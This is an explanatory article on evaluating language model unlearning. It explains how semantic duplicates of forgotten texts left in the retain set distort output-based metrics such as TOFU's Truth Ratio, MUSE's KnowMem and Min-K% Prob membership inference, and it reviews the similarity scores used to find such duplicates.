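# Semantic duplicates across forget and retain sets in language model unlearning, and what they do to output-based evaluation

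## How unlearning is defined and how its success is usually measured

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of some training data from a trained model while preserving the model's other abilities. Much current research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from enormous collections of text to predict the next word. Unlearning is in demand because European data protection law lets people require the erasure of their personal data, authors and newspapers have sued AI companies over copyrighted text, and some developers want models without knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

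Suppose two news agencies, A and B, report the same football match. Their reports agree on the score, the scorers and the late penalty, but share almost no sentences. A company trains a language model on both reports, and agency A later asks the company to remove its report. *WaterDrum* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives news agencies covering the same event as an example of what real training data look like.

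D is the full set of training data. The forget set F holds the texts whose influence the company has to remove, here A's report. The retain set, R = D∖F, is everything else in D, including B's report. The original model is trained on all of D. The retrained model is the one the company would get by training from scratch on R alone. The unlearned model is what an unlearning algorithm produces from the original, usually through a short further round of training that changes its weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. The crudest such algorithm, gradient ascent, trains on the forget set but moves the weights in the opposite direction from ordinary training, so the model gives those texts lower and lower probability. Most others add a term to the training objective to protect performance on the retain set.

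### Retraining as the standard

A's report was not in the retrained model's training data, so nothing in that model can come from it. This makes the retrained model the natural standard for the unlearned model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that the word "unlearning" should be used only where this standard applies. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The formal definition therefore compares probability distributions over models. Unlearning is exact if, for every choice of D and F, the distribution of unlearned models equals the distribution of retrained models. It is approximate, with tolerance τ, if the distance between the two distributions is at most τ.

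Several distances will do, and they may compare weights or behaviour. A popular one comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much one person's data can affect a result. It requires, for every set S of possible outcomes, that

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are close to zero, no test can reliably tell which of the two it has in front of it. That is a demanding condition. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, point out that agreement on a finite set of prompts does not establish it.

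Retraining would meet the definition, but it means repeating all of the training, and removal requests arrive at different times. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks for the removal of her data and Bob does the same 31 days later. The law allows 30 days for each request, so the company cannot wait and handle both together. Retraining is even harder for an outside auditor because the training data are often proprietary, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that evaluators therefore use proxy measures instead of verifying removal itself.

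To avoid the compute needed for full retraining, researchers usually work at a small scale. They fine-tune a finished general model (train it briefly on additional text) on a small D to make the original model, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the general model on R alone to make the retrained one. In most experiments, "retrained" refers only to this fine-tuning. The retrained model takes little compute to make at this scale, but a company with a deployed model usually has to do without one.

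### Three benchmarks

Three benchmarks from 2024 shaped the way researchers test unlearning.

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, January 2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. The task is to make a model fine-tuned on this data forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors do not exist, the model could have learned about them only from the fine-tuning data.

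*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, March 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Qiu and colleagues give the number of questions as 3,668. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy on these questions falls while scores on general tests stay about the same. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. Yoon and colleagues class WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability because it does not define a subset of the training data to delete.

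MUSE, released in July, uses real text, with BBC news articles in one half and the Harry Potter books in the other. Three of its six criteria cover what the data owner wants, which is no verbatim copying, no knowledge of the content, and no sign that the text was in the training data. The other three cover what the company deploying the model wants, such as undamaged performance on everything else.

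In Qiu and colleagues' tables of the literature, 31 studies use TOFU, 17 use WMDP and 10 use MUSE. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still uses WMDP's original measure of forgetting, the fall in accuracy on its questions.

### The Truth Ratio

TOFU's main metric compares the probabilities a model assigns to correct and wrong answers, regardless of what the model generates when asked. For each question, GPT-4 writes a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers with the same sentence structure. For example, one question is about the genre in which the invented author Carmen Montenegro mainly writes. The paraphrase gives her primary genre as historical fiction, and one wrong answer is the same sentence with "romance" instead.

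The evaluator then reads off the probability that the model assigns to each answer, given the question. A long answer is improbable merely because it is long, so the evaluator takes the n-th root of each probability, where n is the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words). The Truth Ratio is

(average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/n) over the five wrong answers) ÷ P(paraphrased correct answer | question)^(1/n).

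Suppose that, for a question about who scored the winning goal in a match, the paraphrased correct answer gets 0.60 after the root and the wrong answers average 0.15. The ratio is then 0.25. A value near 0 means that the model strongly favours the correct answer, 1 means that it has no preference, and a value above 1 means that it favours the wrong answers. On the forget set, evaluators therefore read a higher value as more forgetting. They use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. A model may stop reproducing that wording but still favour the correct answer, in which case the ratio stays below 1.

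Maini and colleagues collect the ratios for every question in the forget set, once from the unlearned model and once from the retrained one. They compare the two groups of ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Its p-value is TOFU's "forget quality". A high p-value means that the test detected no difference between the models. A value below 0.05 means that it detected one, whether the unlearned model has forgotten too little or has overshot.

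Comparing a model trained on all the data with one trained on 90 per cent of it gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. None of the four unlearning algorithms tested achieved a p-value above 0.05 on the smallest task, forgetting two authors. Two authors make only 40 questions, and a test on so few can easily miss a real difference, so these failures are more informative than a pass would have been.

TOFU follows the definition of unlearning because it compares the unlearned model with the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues found that several later studies used TOFU's questions without this comparison and judged forgetting by whether the model failed to reproduce the answer.

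### KnowMem

KnowMem, short for knowledge memorization, is the MUSE metric for questions about the removed text. GPT-4 reads each excerpt of the forget set and writes question-answer pairs from it. One news item yields the question of what position the MP Stuart McDonald has taken up, with the answer that he is the new treasurer of the Scottish National Party. The evaluator puts each question to the model and compares the reply with the reference answer by ROUGE-L, a score for how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. KnowMem is the average:

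KnowMem = (1/|F|) × Σ ROUGE(model's answer to q, reference answer a),

where the sum runs over the question-answer pairs (q, a) drawn from the forget set. On the scale of 0 to 100 that MUSE uses in its results, a high value means that the model still gives the answers in much the same words, and a low value that it does not.

A low value can mean that the model lacks the fact, refuses to answer, or no longer produces sensible language. Gradient ascent reduced KnowMem to 0.0 on the news articles, but also on questions about the retain set, where the original model scored 55.2. The model had lost the ability to answer any of the questions, so the score on the news articles doesn't show whether it had forgotten them.

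### Membership inference by Min-K% Prob

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, start from the idea that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that the model considers very unlikely, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. Their method, Min-K% Prob, looks only at those words:

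1. Compute the logarithm of each token's probability, given the tokens before it.
2. Keep the k per cent of tokens with the lowest values. Shi and colleagues settled on k = 20.
3. Average the values that remain.

In symbols, with E for the number of tokens kept,

Min-K% Prob(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

A log probability is never above zero, so a high score is one close to zero, and it suggests that the text was in the training data. At k = 20, the score for a ten-token sentence from A's report is based on two tokens. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, the score is about −3.8. If training on the report raises those probabilities to 0.2 and 0.3, the score is about −1.4.

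Researchers measure how well such a score works with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen outside text. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Min-K% Prob averaged 0.72 over five models, which was better than competing methods at the time but far from proving that any particular text was in the training data.

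The score worked almost as well when Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the texts first (0.74 instead of 0.76 on one model, and 0.74 both times on another), so it evidently depends on more than exact wording. This may be partly due to how the test was built. The training texts were old Wikipedia articles, while the outside texts described events from 2023 or later, which would be unfamiliar to the model in any phrasing.

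MUSE turns the method into a measure of unlearning, PrivLeak. It uses Min-K% Prob to separate the forget set from a held-out set, similar texts that no model in the experiment has seen, and compares the resulting AUC with that of the retrained model:

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model.

MUSE orients the scale so that an AUC near 0 means the forget set still looks like training data. On the news articles, the original model therefore gets a PrivLeak of −99.8 per cent, and the retrained model gets 0 by construction. Lee and colleagues accept anything within 5 per cent of zero. A large negative value means too much of the text's influence remains. A large positive value means the model now assigns the text an abnormally low probability, which can also reveal that the text was in the original training data. An algorithm that combines gradient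 ascent with training on the retain set, for example, gets 108.1 per cent.

Min-K% Prob is a membership inference method that needs no auxiliary models. Qiu and colleagues report a view that membership inference is unsuitable for language models because it typically requires training many auxiliary models, but this objection does not apply to Min-K% Prob. *Gap-K%* (2026) still counts it among the leading methods, along with a successor, Min-K%++, which normalises the log probabilities before averaging them.

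### The expectation of failure on the forget set

Evaluation has grown more careful since these metrics appeared. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to August 2026, ask for six kinds of evidence, including evidence that the unlearning resists attempts to recover the text and persists after later updates to the model. They also warn that a model's refusal to answer does not establish that the text has been removed. But according to Yoon and colleagues, the most common sign of success is still that the model no longer gives the reference answer to questions about the forget set.

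The definition requires an unlearned model to behave like the retrained model, whose behavior has to be measured. It does not require the unlearned model to do badly on the forgotten text, although the usual way of measuring success assumes this and few studies state the assumption. On MUSE's news articles, the original model scores 63.9 on KnowMem and the retrained model scores 33.1, even though the retrained model never saw those articles. Some of the retrained model's points may be luck, since ROUGE-L gives credit for any shared words, and some may come from facts that the model learned elsewhere.

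MUSE defines an ideal unlearned model as one that matches the retrained model on any metric, but it also requires that the unlearned model be unable to answer questions about the forget set, and it counts scores far below the retrained model's 33.1 as successes. By its own definition, a score of 0.0 misses the standard by 33.1 points.

The assumption is fairly safe for TOFU's invented authors, because no other text mentions them. It isn't safe for the football match, because B's report stays in the retain set and a model retrained without A's report can still learn from it who scored the winning goal. The retrained model may well answer a question about the goal correctly, and an evaluator who expects it to fail would conclude that the company had ignored A's request.

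## What counts as a semantic duplicate and how similarity is scored

B's report is in the retain set and repeats most of A's report in other words. An evaluator has to find such texts before accounting for them. A training set is far too large to read, so researchers use automatic scores, some of which compare wording and others meaning. How many duplicates they find depends heavily on the score and cut-off they choose.

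### Kinds of overlap

Suppose A's report contains the sentence "Silva's penalty in the 88th minute gave Rovers a 2–1 win over United." A retained text can relate to that sentence in five ways.

| Relation | Meaning | Example of a retained text |
|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | The same text | "Silva's penalty in the 88th minute gave Rovers a 2–1 win over United." |
| Near-duplicate | The same text with small edits | "Silva's 88th-minute penalty gave Rovers a 2–1 win over United." |
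| Semantic duplicate | The same content in other words | "Rovers beat United 2–1 after Silva scored from the spot two minutes from time." |
| Topical overlap | The same subject with different content | "Silva joined Rovers from United in January." |
| Correlated fact | Different content that makes part of the forgotten content certain or likely | "United lost first place in the league with Saturday's defeat at Rovers." |

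The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. Small edits usually preserve the meaning, but changing "2–1" to "1–2" contradicts A's report, so that near-duplicate is not a semantic duplicate. Other edits leave a sentence the same for a human reader but drastically change the tokens a model receives. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped the case of letters, which might turn "This is a string" into "THIS Is A stRing". Recognizing a paraphrase can also require background knowledge. A reader must know that a match lasts 90 minutes to see that "two minutes from time" means the 88th minute.

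Whole texts are even harder to judge because they rarely match completely. If B's report includes the winning goal but omits a sending-off that A described, it duplicates A's report for a question about the goal but not for one about the sending-off. Duplication can also hold in only one direction. A long review of the season may contain everything in A's report, even though the report contains very little of what is in the review.

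Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, faced the same difficulty with a related problem, test questions leaking into training data. They define duplicates functionally, so a training item is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second. A training item that is more general than the test item therefore counts if the same algorithm solves both, even though the two are not equivalent.

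Applied to unlearning, this definition would count a retained text as a duplicate whenever learning from it is enough to answer the questions about the forgotten text. B's report would be a duplicate for questions about the winning goal, whatever else it omits. This is probably the most useful definition for an evaluator who tests with questions. However, it counts some correlated facts as duplicates, and it doesn't cover cases where several retained texts together support an answer that none of them contains.

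Duplicates and merely similar texts also have different effects in training. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent. When they fine-tuned the model instead on the non-duplicate training texts most similar to the test problems, accuracy stayed between 65 and 69 per cent.

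Lu and colleagues avoid the problem of defining a semantic duplicate by making the duplicates themselves. They therefore know which texts are duplicates, whereas a company with an ordinary training set has to search for them. Their dataset WaterDrum-Ax contains 8,000 abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of scientific papers, in 20 subject categories that each stand for one data owner. A second dataset, WaterDrum-TOFU, is a version of TOFU. For exact duplicates, they copy the whole forget set into the retain set. For semantic duplicates, they add to the retain set a GPT-4 paraphrase of every text in the forget set.

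### Scores that compare wording

The usual search looks for shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Liu and colleagues give the definition in its simplest form. A text x is a member of a dataset D if x shares at least one n-gram with some text in D:

x is an n-gram member of D if n-grams(x) ∩ n-grams(d) ≠ ∅ for some d in D.

If n is the full length of x, only verbatim copies count as members, while a smaller n also includes partial copies. Developers have used several variants of this test to look for test questions in their training data. OpenAI searched for shared 50-character strings for GPT-4, and Meta searched for shared eight-token runs for Llama 3. MinHash, a common method for removing duplicates from large collections, quickly estimates the proportion of n-grams that two texts share.

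All of these depend on the wording. Lu and colleagues give "The rat was captured by the cat" as a paraphrase of "The cat caught the rat". The two sentences share no three-word sequence, so with n = 3 the paraphrase does not make the original a member. With n = 2 it does, because both sentences contain "the cat" and "the rat", but any other text containing "the cat" would also make the original a member. Lowering n enough to include paraphrases also includes many unrelated texts.

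Spiesberger and colleagues measured how often such filters fail by applying the published ones to pairs of programming problems they had confirmed as semantic duplicates. The GPT-3 filter, which looks for a shared run of 13 words, removed 6.09 per cent of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of contest problems, and 0.10 per cent for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. All the filters combined removed 10.87 per cent for CodeForces and 0.57 per cent for MBPP. The filters may catch more duplicates in ordinary prose, since two reports of the same sports match have to use the same names and often use the same stock phrases.

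Near-duplicates can also escape n-gram filters. Liu and colleagues filtered passages out of a model's training data, but the model could still complete some of them. When they searched the corpus for text within 20 edits of a few of these passages, they found that the filter had missed near-duplicates of every one. Search tools that accept inexact matches find some of the duplicates that exact matching misses. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes one such tool, which flagged 36 test questions that an exact search had passed. Several of them were classed as semantic contamination in a manual check.

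ROUGE-L, the score that KnowMem uses to compare answers, gives a degree of overlap instead of a yes or no. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Lu and colleagues use the recall version, which divides by the length of the reference text:

ROUGE-L recall = LCS(reference, other text) ÷ number of words in the reference.

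When "The cat caught the rat" is the reference, the paraphrase shares at most two words with it in the same order, such as "the" and "cat" or "the" and "rat". The LCS is therefore 2, and since the reference has 5 words, the recall is 0.40 although the meaning is the same. With the paraphrase as the reference, the recall is 2 ÷ 7, or 0.29. "The rat caught the cat" reverses the original's meaning but shares "the", "caught" and "the" with it in order, so this false statement has a recall of 0.60 against the original, higher than the true paraphrase.

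### The STS score

Semantic textual similarity is meant to avoid this by comparing meaning. The calculation uses a sentence encoder, a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers:

1. The encoder splits the text into tokens and computes a vector for each one, taking the surrounding tokens into account.
2. It combines the token vectors into a single vector, a step known as pooling. The result is the text's embedding.
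3. The evaluator obtains the embedding of the second text in the same way and takes the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

If u and v are the two embeddings, the score is

STS = cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (‖u‖ ‖v‖) = Σ uᵢvᵢ ÷ (√Σ uᵢ² × √Σ vᵢ²).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so their score is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96.

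Lu and colleagues use the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, which was trained on about a billion sentence pairs, according to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025). Such training moves the embeddings of related sentences closer together. But sentences can be related without having the same content, and this causes much of the trouble with the score.

### Measured similarities

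Lu and colleagues report the following values, the paraphrase figures being averages over a dataset and the last two rows single examples.

| Texts compared | STS | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Abstracts and their GPT-4 paraphrases (WaterDrum-Ax) | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| TOFU texts and their GPT-4 paraphrases (WaterDrum-TOFU) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Reports of one football match by Reuters and The Straits Times | 0.90 | not given |
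| Two arXiv abstracts on related subjects | 0.88 | not given |

The figures for the abstracts come from the paper's appendix, while its main text gives 0.94 and about 0.65. With either set of figures, the paraphrases have STS scores close to those of exact copies, although roughly a third of the original wording has gone or moved. They are also closer to their originals than the two match reports are to each other, because agencies choose different details and quote different people, whereas GPT-4 was told to restate one text. The semantic duplicates in these experiments therefore match more closely in meaning than most that a company would find in its own data.

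Both abstracts in the last row are about astronomy and come from the same team, although Lu and colleagues describe them as materials science abstracts by different authors. Guo, Bacon and colleagues (2023), in *Median surface-brightness profiles of Lyman-α haloes in the MUSE Extremely Deep Field*, measured how the faint glow around distant galaxies weakens with distance from the galaxy. (MUSE here is an astronomical instrument, not the unlearning benchmark.) The other paper, *Spatially-resolved Spectroscopic Analysis of Lyα Haloes* (2023), refers to the first as the team's previous work and examines how the glow's spectrum changes with that distance.

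The two abstracts share a sample of 155 galaxies and much of their vocabulary, but their findings differ. The first reports that the glow extends to about 270 kiloparsecs, which a reader could not learn from the second. By the definitions above, the pair counts as topical overlap with a few shared facts. It scores 0.88, only 0.02 below the match reports, which Lu and colleagues offer as a real case of semantic similarity. One pair of each kind is little evidence about the averages, but the galaxy pair shows that texts with different content can score in this range.

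For comparison, Liu and Shu (2026) found in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* that the same encoder gives random pairs of Reddit comments an average similarity of 0.111. In Lu and colleagues' data, model outputs about papers in a single field of mathematics average 0.67. The score easily separates unrelated texts from related ones, and the difficult distinctions are all near the top of the scale.

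### Where sentence embeddings go wrong

Negation is the best-documented weakness, and Truong and colleagues tested it on all-mpnet-base-v2 itself. When they compared sentences with "Global warming is real," the encoder gave a higher similarity score to the contradiction "Global warming is a hoax" (0.81) than to the agreeing sentence "There is no doubt that global warming is real" (0.78).

Broader tests show similar failures. Truong and colleagues also used NevIR, a test in which each item has two contrasting queries and one relevant document for each. An encoder passes an item only if it ranks the two documents correctly for both queries. Random guessing would pass 25 per cent of items, but all-mpnet-base-v2 passed only 8.1 per cent. It probably scored below chance because an encoder insensitive to negation prefers the same document for both queries, and so gets one of them wrong. *Semantic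 Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most of the general-purpose encoders tested did not score a paraphrase of a headline well above the headline's negation.

Training the encoder further on negated and hedged sentences helps. When Truong and colleagues did this, the "hoax" score fell to 0.39 and the NevIR result rose to 40.6 per cent, but the average result on standard similarity tests fell from 80.3 to 77.5.

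Numbers cause similar errors. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 widely used encoders on artificial financial text and found that they generally struggled with numerical detail. Their example is a company whose market share grew by 2 per cent in one sentence and by 20 per cent in another. These experiments concern negation and numbers, but a changed name may well cause similar errors, since it also replaces a word or two in an otherwise identical sentence.

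Such errors matter for unlearning. Suppose the retain set contains a correction saying that Silva did not take the penalty. The correction might get a high STS score against A's report, and an evaluator would then list it as a duplicate and expect the retrained model to name Silva. But training on the correction should make the model less likely to name him. Likewise, the averages of 0.96 and 0.97 for GPT-4's paraphrases do not establish that GPT-4 preserved every figure and every "not".

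Text length can raise similarity scores, depending on the encoder. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and measured the average similarity between comments at each length. As the length increased from 10 words to 150, the average rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with the encoder BGE but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder that Lu and colleagues chose. Length alone seems to have little effect on all-mpnet-base-v2's scores, at least up to 150 words.

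*Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) attributes the crowding of embeddings to pooling combined with changes of subject within a text, and argues that length itself may not be the cause. It compares long texts made by repeating one sentence, joining consecutive sentences, and joining random sentences. If this is right, a season review with one paragraph on the match is likely to be missed, even if that paragraph duplicates A's report in full, because the review's single embedding mixes the paragraph with everything else. Dividing long texts into passages and scoring each one separately reduces the problem.

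### Choosing a threshold

Identifying duplicates from similarity scores requires a threshold, and no single value works for every encoder. Liu and Shu's random pairs of Reddit comments have an average similarity of 0.111 with all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.520 with BGE and 0.924 with DeBERTa-v3, which was not trained for sentence similarity. A threshold of 0.9 would be strict for all-mpnet-base-v2, but with DeBERTa-v3 it would count the average random pair as a duplicate.

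Even with a single encoder, a similarity threshold misclassifies some pairs. Spiesberger and colleagues used a large encoder, llama-embed-nemotron-8B, to search Olmo 3's training data for texts similar to programming problems. Among the pairs they sampled with a cosine above 0.8, between 60 and 85 per cent were duplicates. The best match was a semantic duplicate for 28.4 per cent of the CodeForces problems, but 75.9 per cent had a duplicate among their 100 best matches, so many duplicates scored lower than texts that were not duplicates.

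For this reason they used the cosine only to select candidates and had a language model judge each pair. They checked the judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96 per cent of the equivalent or identical pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5 per cent of the others. It was weaker where one problem contained the other, missing 30.4 per cent of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5 per cent for MBPP. Using a judge takes much more computation than applying a threshold, but it tests what an evaluator needs to know, whether one text supplies the content of the other.

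In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (August 2026), Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan relied on a threshold alone. They built a benchmark for removing single scientific claims from a model. They extracted claims from papers and wrote questions about each claim for the forget set. For each forgotten paper, they also selected the most similar paper it cites and wrote questions about that paper's claims for part of the retain set.

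To check for overlap, Paul and colleagues compared every question about a forgotten paper with the questions about the retained papers and kept the highest cosine similarity for each. These values mostly lay between 0.45 and 0.65, with a mean near 0.53, and none reached 0.8, the threshold they set for significant overlap. They concluded that the retain set was "effectively disjoint" from the forget set.

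The check rules out one gross error, a nearly identical question in both sets under unrelated papers, but it gives much weaker support to the broader conclusion. For each forgotten paper, the comparison leaves out the corresponding retained paper, a cited paper selected for its similarity and therefore the most likely place to find an overlap. The comparison also covers only the questions, not the claims behind them. A true-or-false question and a fill-in-the-blank question can test the same claim in considerably different words.

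The benchmark allows a better test of the threshold. Paul and colleagues divided the questions about each forgotten claim into two sets with different question types, so questions about the same claim can be paired across the sets. Scoring these pairs would show how similar two questions are when they concern the same claim. If many pairs scored below 0.8, the absence of scores above 0.8 between any two sets would be weak evidence that they share no claims.

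A more basic limitation is that the check covers only the benchmark. The forgotten papers come from Dolma, an open collection of about three trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. The full retain set is the rest of the training data, including later papers that repeat a forgotten paper's claim and reviews that summarise it. In its computer science part, the benchmark represents this retain set with 1,060 questions about cited papers. Low similarity between the two sets of questions doesn't show whether the claim occurs elsewhere in the training data. Only a search of that data could show this. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 260 gigabytes, and computing the embeddings alone took about two days on eight H100 processors. Their search included all the texts from the later stages of Olmo 3's training, but only 1 per cent of the data from the first stage.

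## Why a model retrained without a text can still produce it

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the training texts, taken together, more probable. A's report and B's report both name Silva as the scorer of the winning goal, so both move the weights in much the same direction. When the company retrains without A's report, B's report still moves the weights that way, so the retrained model can still name Silva.

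A model also learns less from the second of two equivalent texts, because a text changes the weights less when the model already predicts it well. For example, a model that already gives "Silva" a probability of 0.9 learns little from another report that names him.

### A model that counts

A language model does not keep counts, but a model that only counts makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose that every training text containing a certain phrase continues it with the same word, and call these texts copies. The model also adds one imaginary text, divided equally among 1,000 possible next words, so that no word has a probability of zero. The probability of the word after the phrase is then

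(copies + 0.001) ÷ (copies + 1).

The last column of the table gives the rise in the loss. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability.

| Copies before removal | Copies after removing one | Probability before | Probability after | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 6.22 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
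| 10 | 9 | 0.909 | 0.900 | 0.01 |

Removing the only copy makes the word almost vanish from the model's output. If a second copy remains, the word is still by far the most likely continuation, and the loss rises by about a twentieth as much. With c copies, removing one lowers the word's probability by 0.999 ÷ (c × (c + 1)), so the effect shrinks quickly as c grows.

Removing two copies together has a larger effect than the sum of removing each one alone. Removing either A's report or B's report lowers the probability by 0.167, while removing both lowers it by 0.666, twice the sum of the separate effects. An auditor who tested one deletion at a time would conclude that neither report mattered much, although the model can give the answer only because of them.

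This calculation treats a paraphrase as a full copy, which probably overstates its effect. If B's report counted as only half a copy of A's, removing A's report would lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.33. That is a larger drop, but the word would still be hundreds of times more likely than without either report.

Language models can learn a text from altered copies of it. In an experiment described in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers put ten altered copies of a reference sequence into a model's training data and then ran a membership test on the reference. Replacing four tokens in the copies lowered the test's mean AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87. However, these copies kept most of the original wording, unlike a paraphrase.

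A model trained on a paraphrase of a text can learn what the text says without learning to prefer its wording. *Hubble* (2025) took pairs of sentences that paraphrase each other, inserted one of each pair into the training data, and tested which of the two the model gave a higher probability. Models began to prefer the inserted version with as few as four copies. A model trained on each report only once may therefore barely distinguish A's wording from B's. Unlearning experiments usually repeat their texts much more often. Lu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned on their abstracts for 20 epochs (complete passes through the data), which gives a model more opportunity to learn the exact wording.

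### Counterfactual influence

The difference that a text makes, given everything else in the training data, is its counterfactual influence. "Counterfactual" refers to the comparison with a model that never had the text. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined a text's influence on the model's prediction of that same text as

mem(x) = average of M(A(S), x) over S with x − average of M(A(S), x) over S without x.

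Here S is a random subset of the training data, A is the training algorithm, and M measures how well the resulting model predicts x. Zhang and colleagues used the proportion of tokens in x that the model predicted correctly. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. They could reuse the same models for every text by comparing the models trained on it with those that were not.

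Zhang and colleagues' examples fit the counting model. Training on a news report about a Texas school that withdrew a student's suspension raised accuracy on that report by 28 percentage points. For each of two notices about stock options, the gain was only 3.6 points. The notices came from one template and differed mainly in the company's name and the prices, and the training data contained many more like them. Across the data, they found that this influence fell as the number of duplicates rose.

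A low influence score can also mean that the model failed to learn a text even when trained on it, as happened with badly formatted text. To identify a duplicate, the evaluator therefore also has to check that the model predicts the text well without having trained on it.

The same comparison can measure the influence of one text on another, by testing how well models predict text A when text B is or isn't in their training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, did this for every pair among 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 paired each of 100 questions with five versions of its answer: the original and four with one token replaced by a random one. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), each on a random half of the records.

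Including a unique record in training lowered the loss on it by 1.410 on average, compared with 0.495 for a record with near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced answers from records with near-duplicates more closely, with a mean BLEU score (a measure of shared wording) of 0.363, compared with 0.070 for unique records. Deleting a record with near-duplicates would therefore have less effect, even though the model is better at reproducing it.

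The influence of the other records explains the difference. The largest influence on a record was on average 9.1 times the second largest when the record was unique, but only 1.3 times when it had near-duplicates. In the example Meeus and colleagues examined, the five largest influences came from the record itself and its four altered versions. They also found near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs. One photograph there had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and a nearly identical photograph had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

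These averages are taken over random training sets, but a deletion request concerns one particular retain set. In Meeus and colleagues' experiment, each near-duplicate was missing from half of the training sets, and all four were missing from about one in sixteen. The company's retain set does contain B's report. In the counting model, A's influence is 0.50 without B's report and 0.167 with it, so the average is 0.33 if half of the training sets contain B's report. Such an average can therefore overstate the effect of deleting A's report while keeping B's.

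### Outputs for a forgotten text and its retained twin

Lu and colleagues directly tested the effect on a model's outputs. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set and its added duplicates, but not on the forgotten abstracts. They then prompted the model separately with the first 50 tokens of each forgotten abstract and of its retained twin, let it generate up to 200 tokens each time, and compared the two outputs by STS score.

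| Abstracts used for the two queries | Mean STS between the outputs |
|---|---|
| A forgotten abstract and its exact duplicate | 0.96 |
| A forgotten abstract and its semantic duplicate | 0.87 |
| Abstracts from the same subject category (probability theory) | 0.67 |

The first figure is mainly useful as a ceiling. An exact duplicate begins with the same 50 tokens, so the two queries should be identical and the outputs should differ only because the model samples each token at random according to its probabilities. Against that ceiling, 0.87 is high. The openings of a paraphrase and its original share only part of their wording, but the outputs are far closer than for two abstracts on the same subject. Lu and colleagues take this as confirmation that a model gives similar outputs for similar texts in the forget and retain sets.

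The result does not show that the retained duplicate caused the similarity, because two openings with the same meaning would probably lead to similar continuations even in a model trained on neither abstract. To measure the duplicate's contribution, the researchers would have to repeat the queries on such a model. They could do this, since their experiments include a setting without duplicates, but they published similarity figures only for the settings with duplicates.

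### Pretraining again without the completed passages

Liu and colleagues studied retraining from scratch, including the general training that most unlearning experiments leave untouched. They trained four models of 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained each model on the same 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

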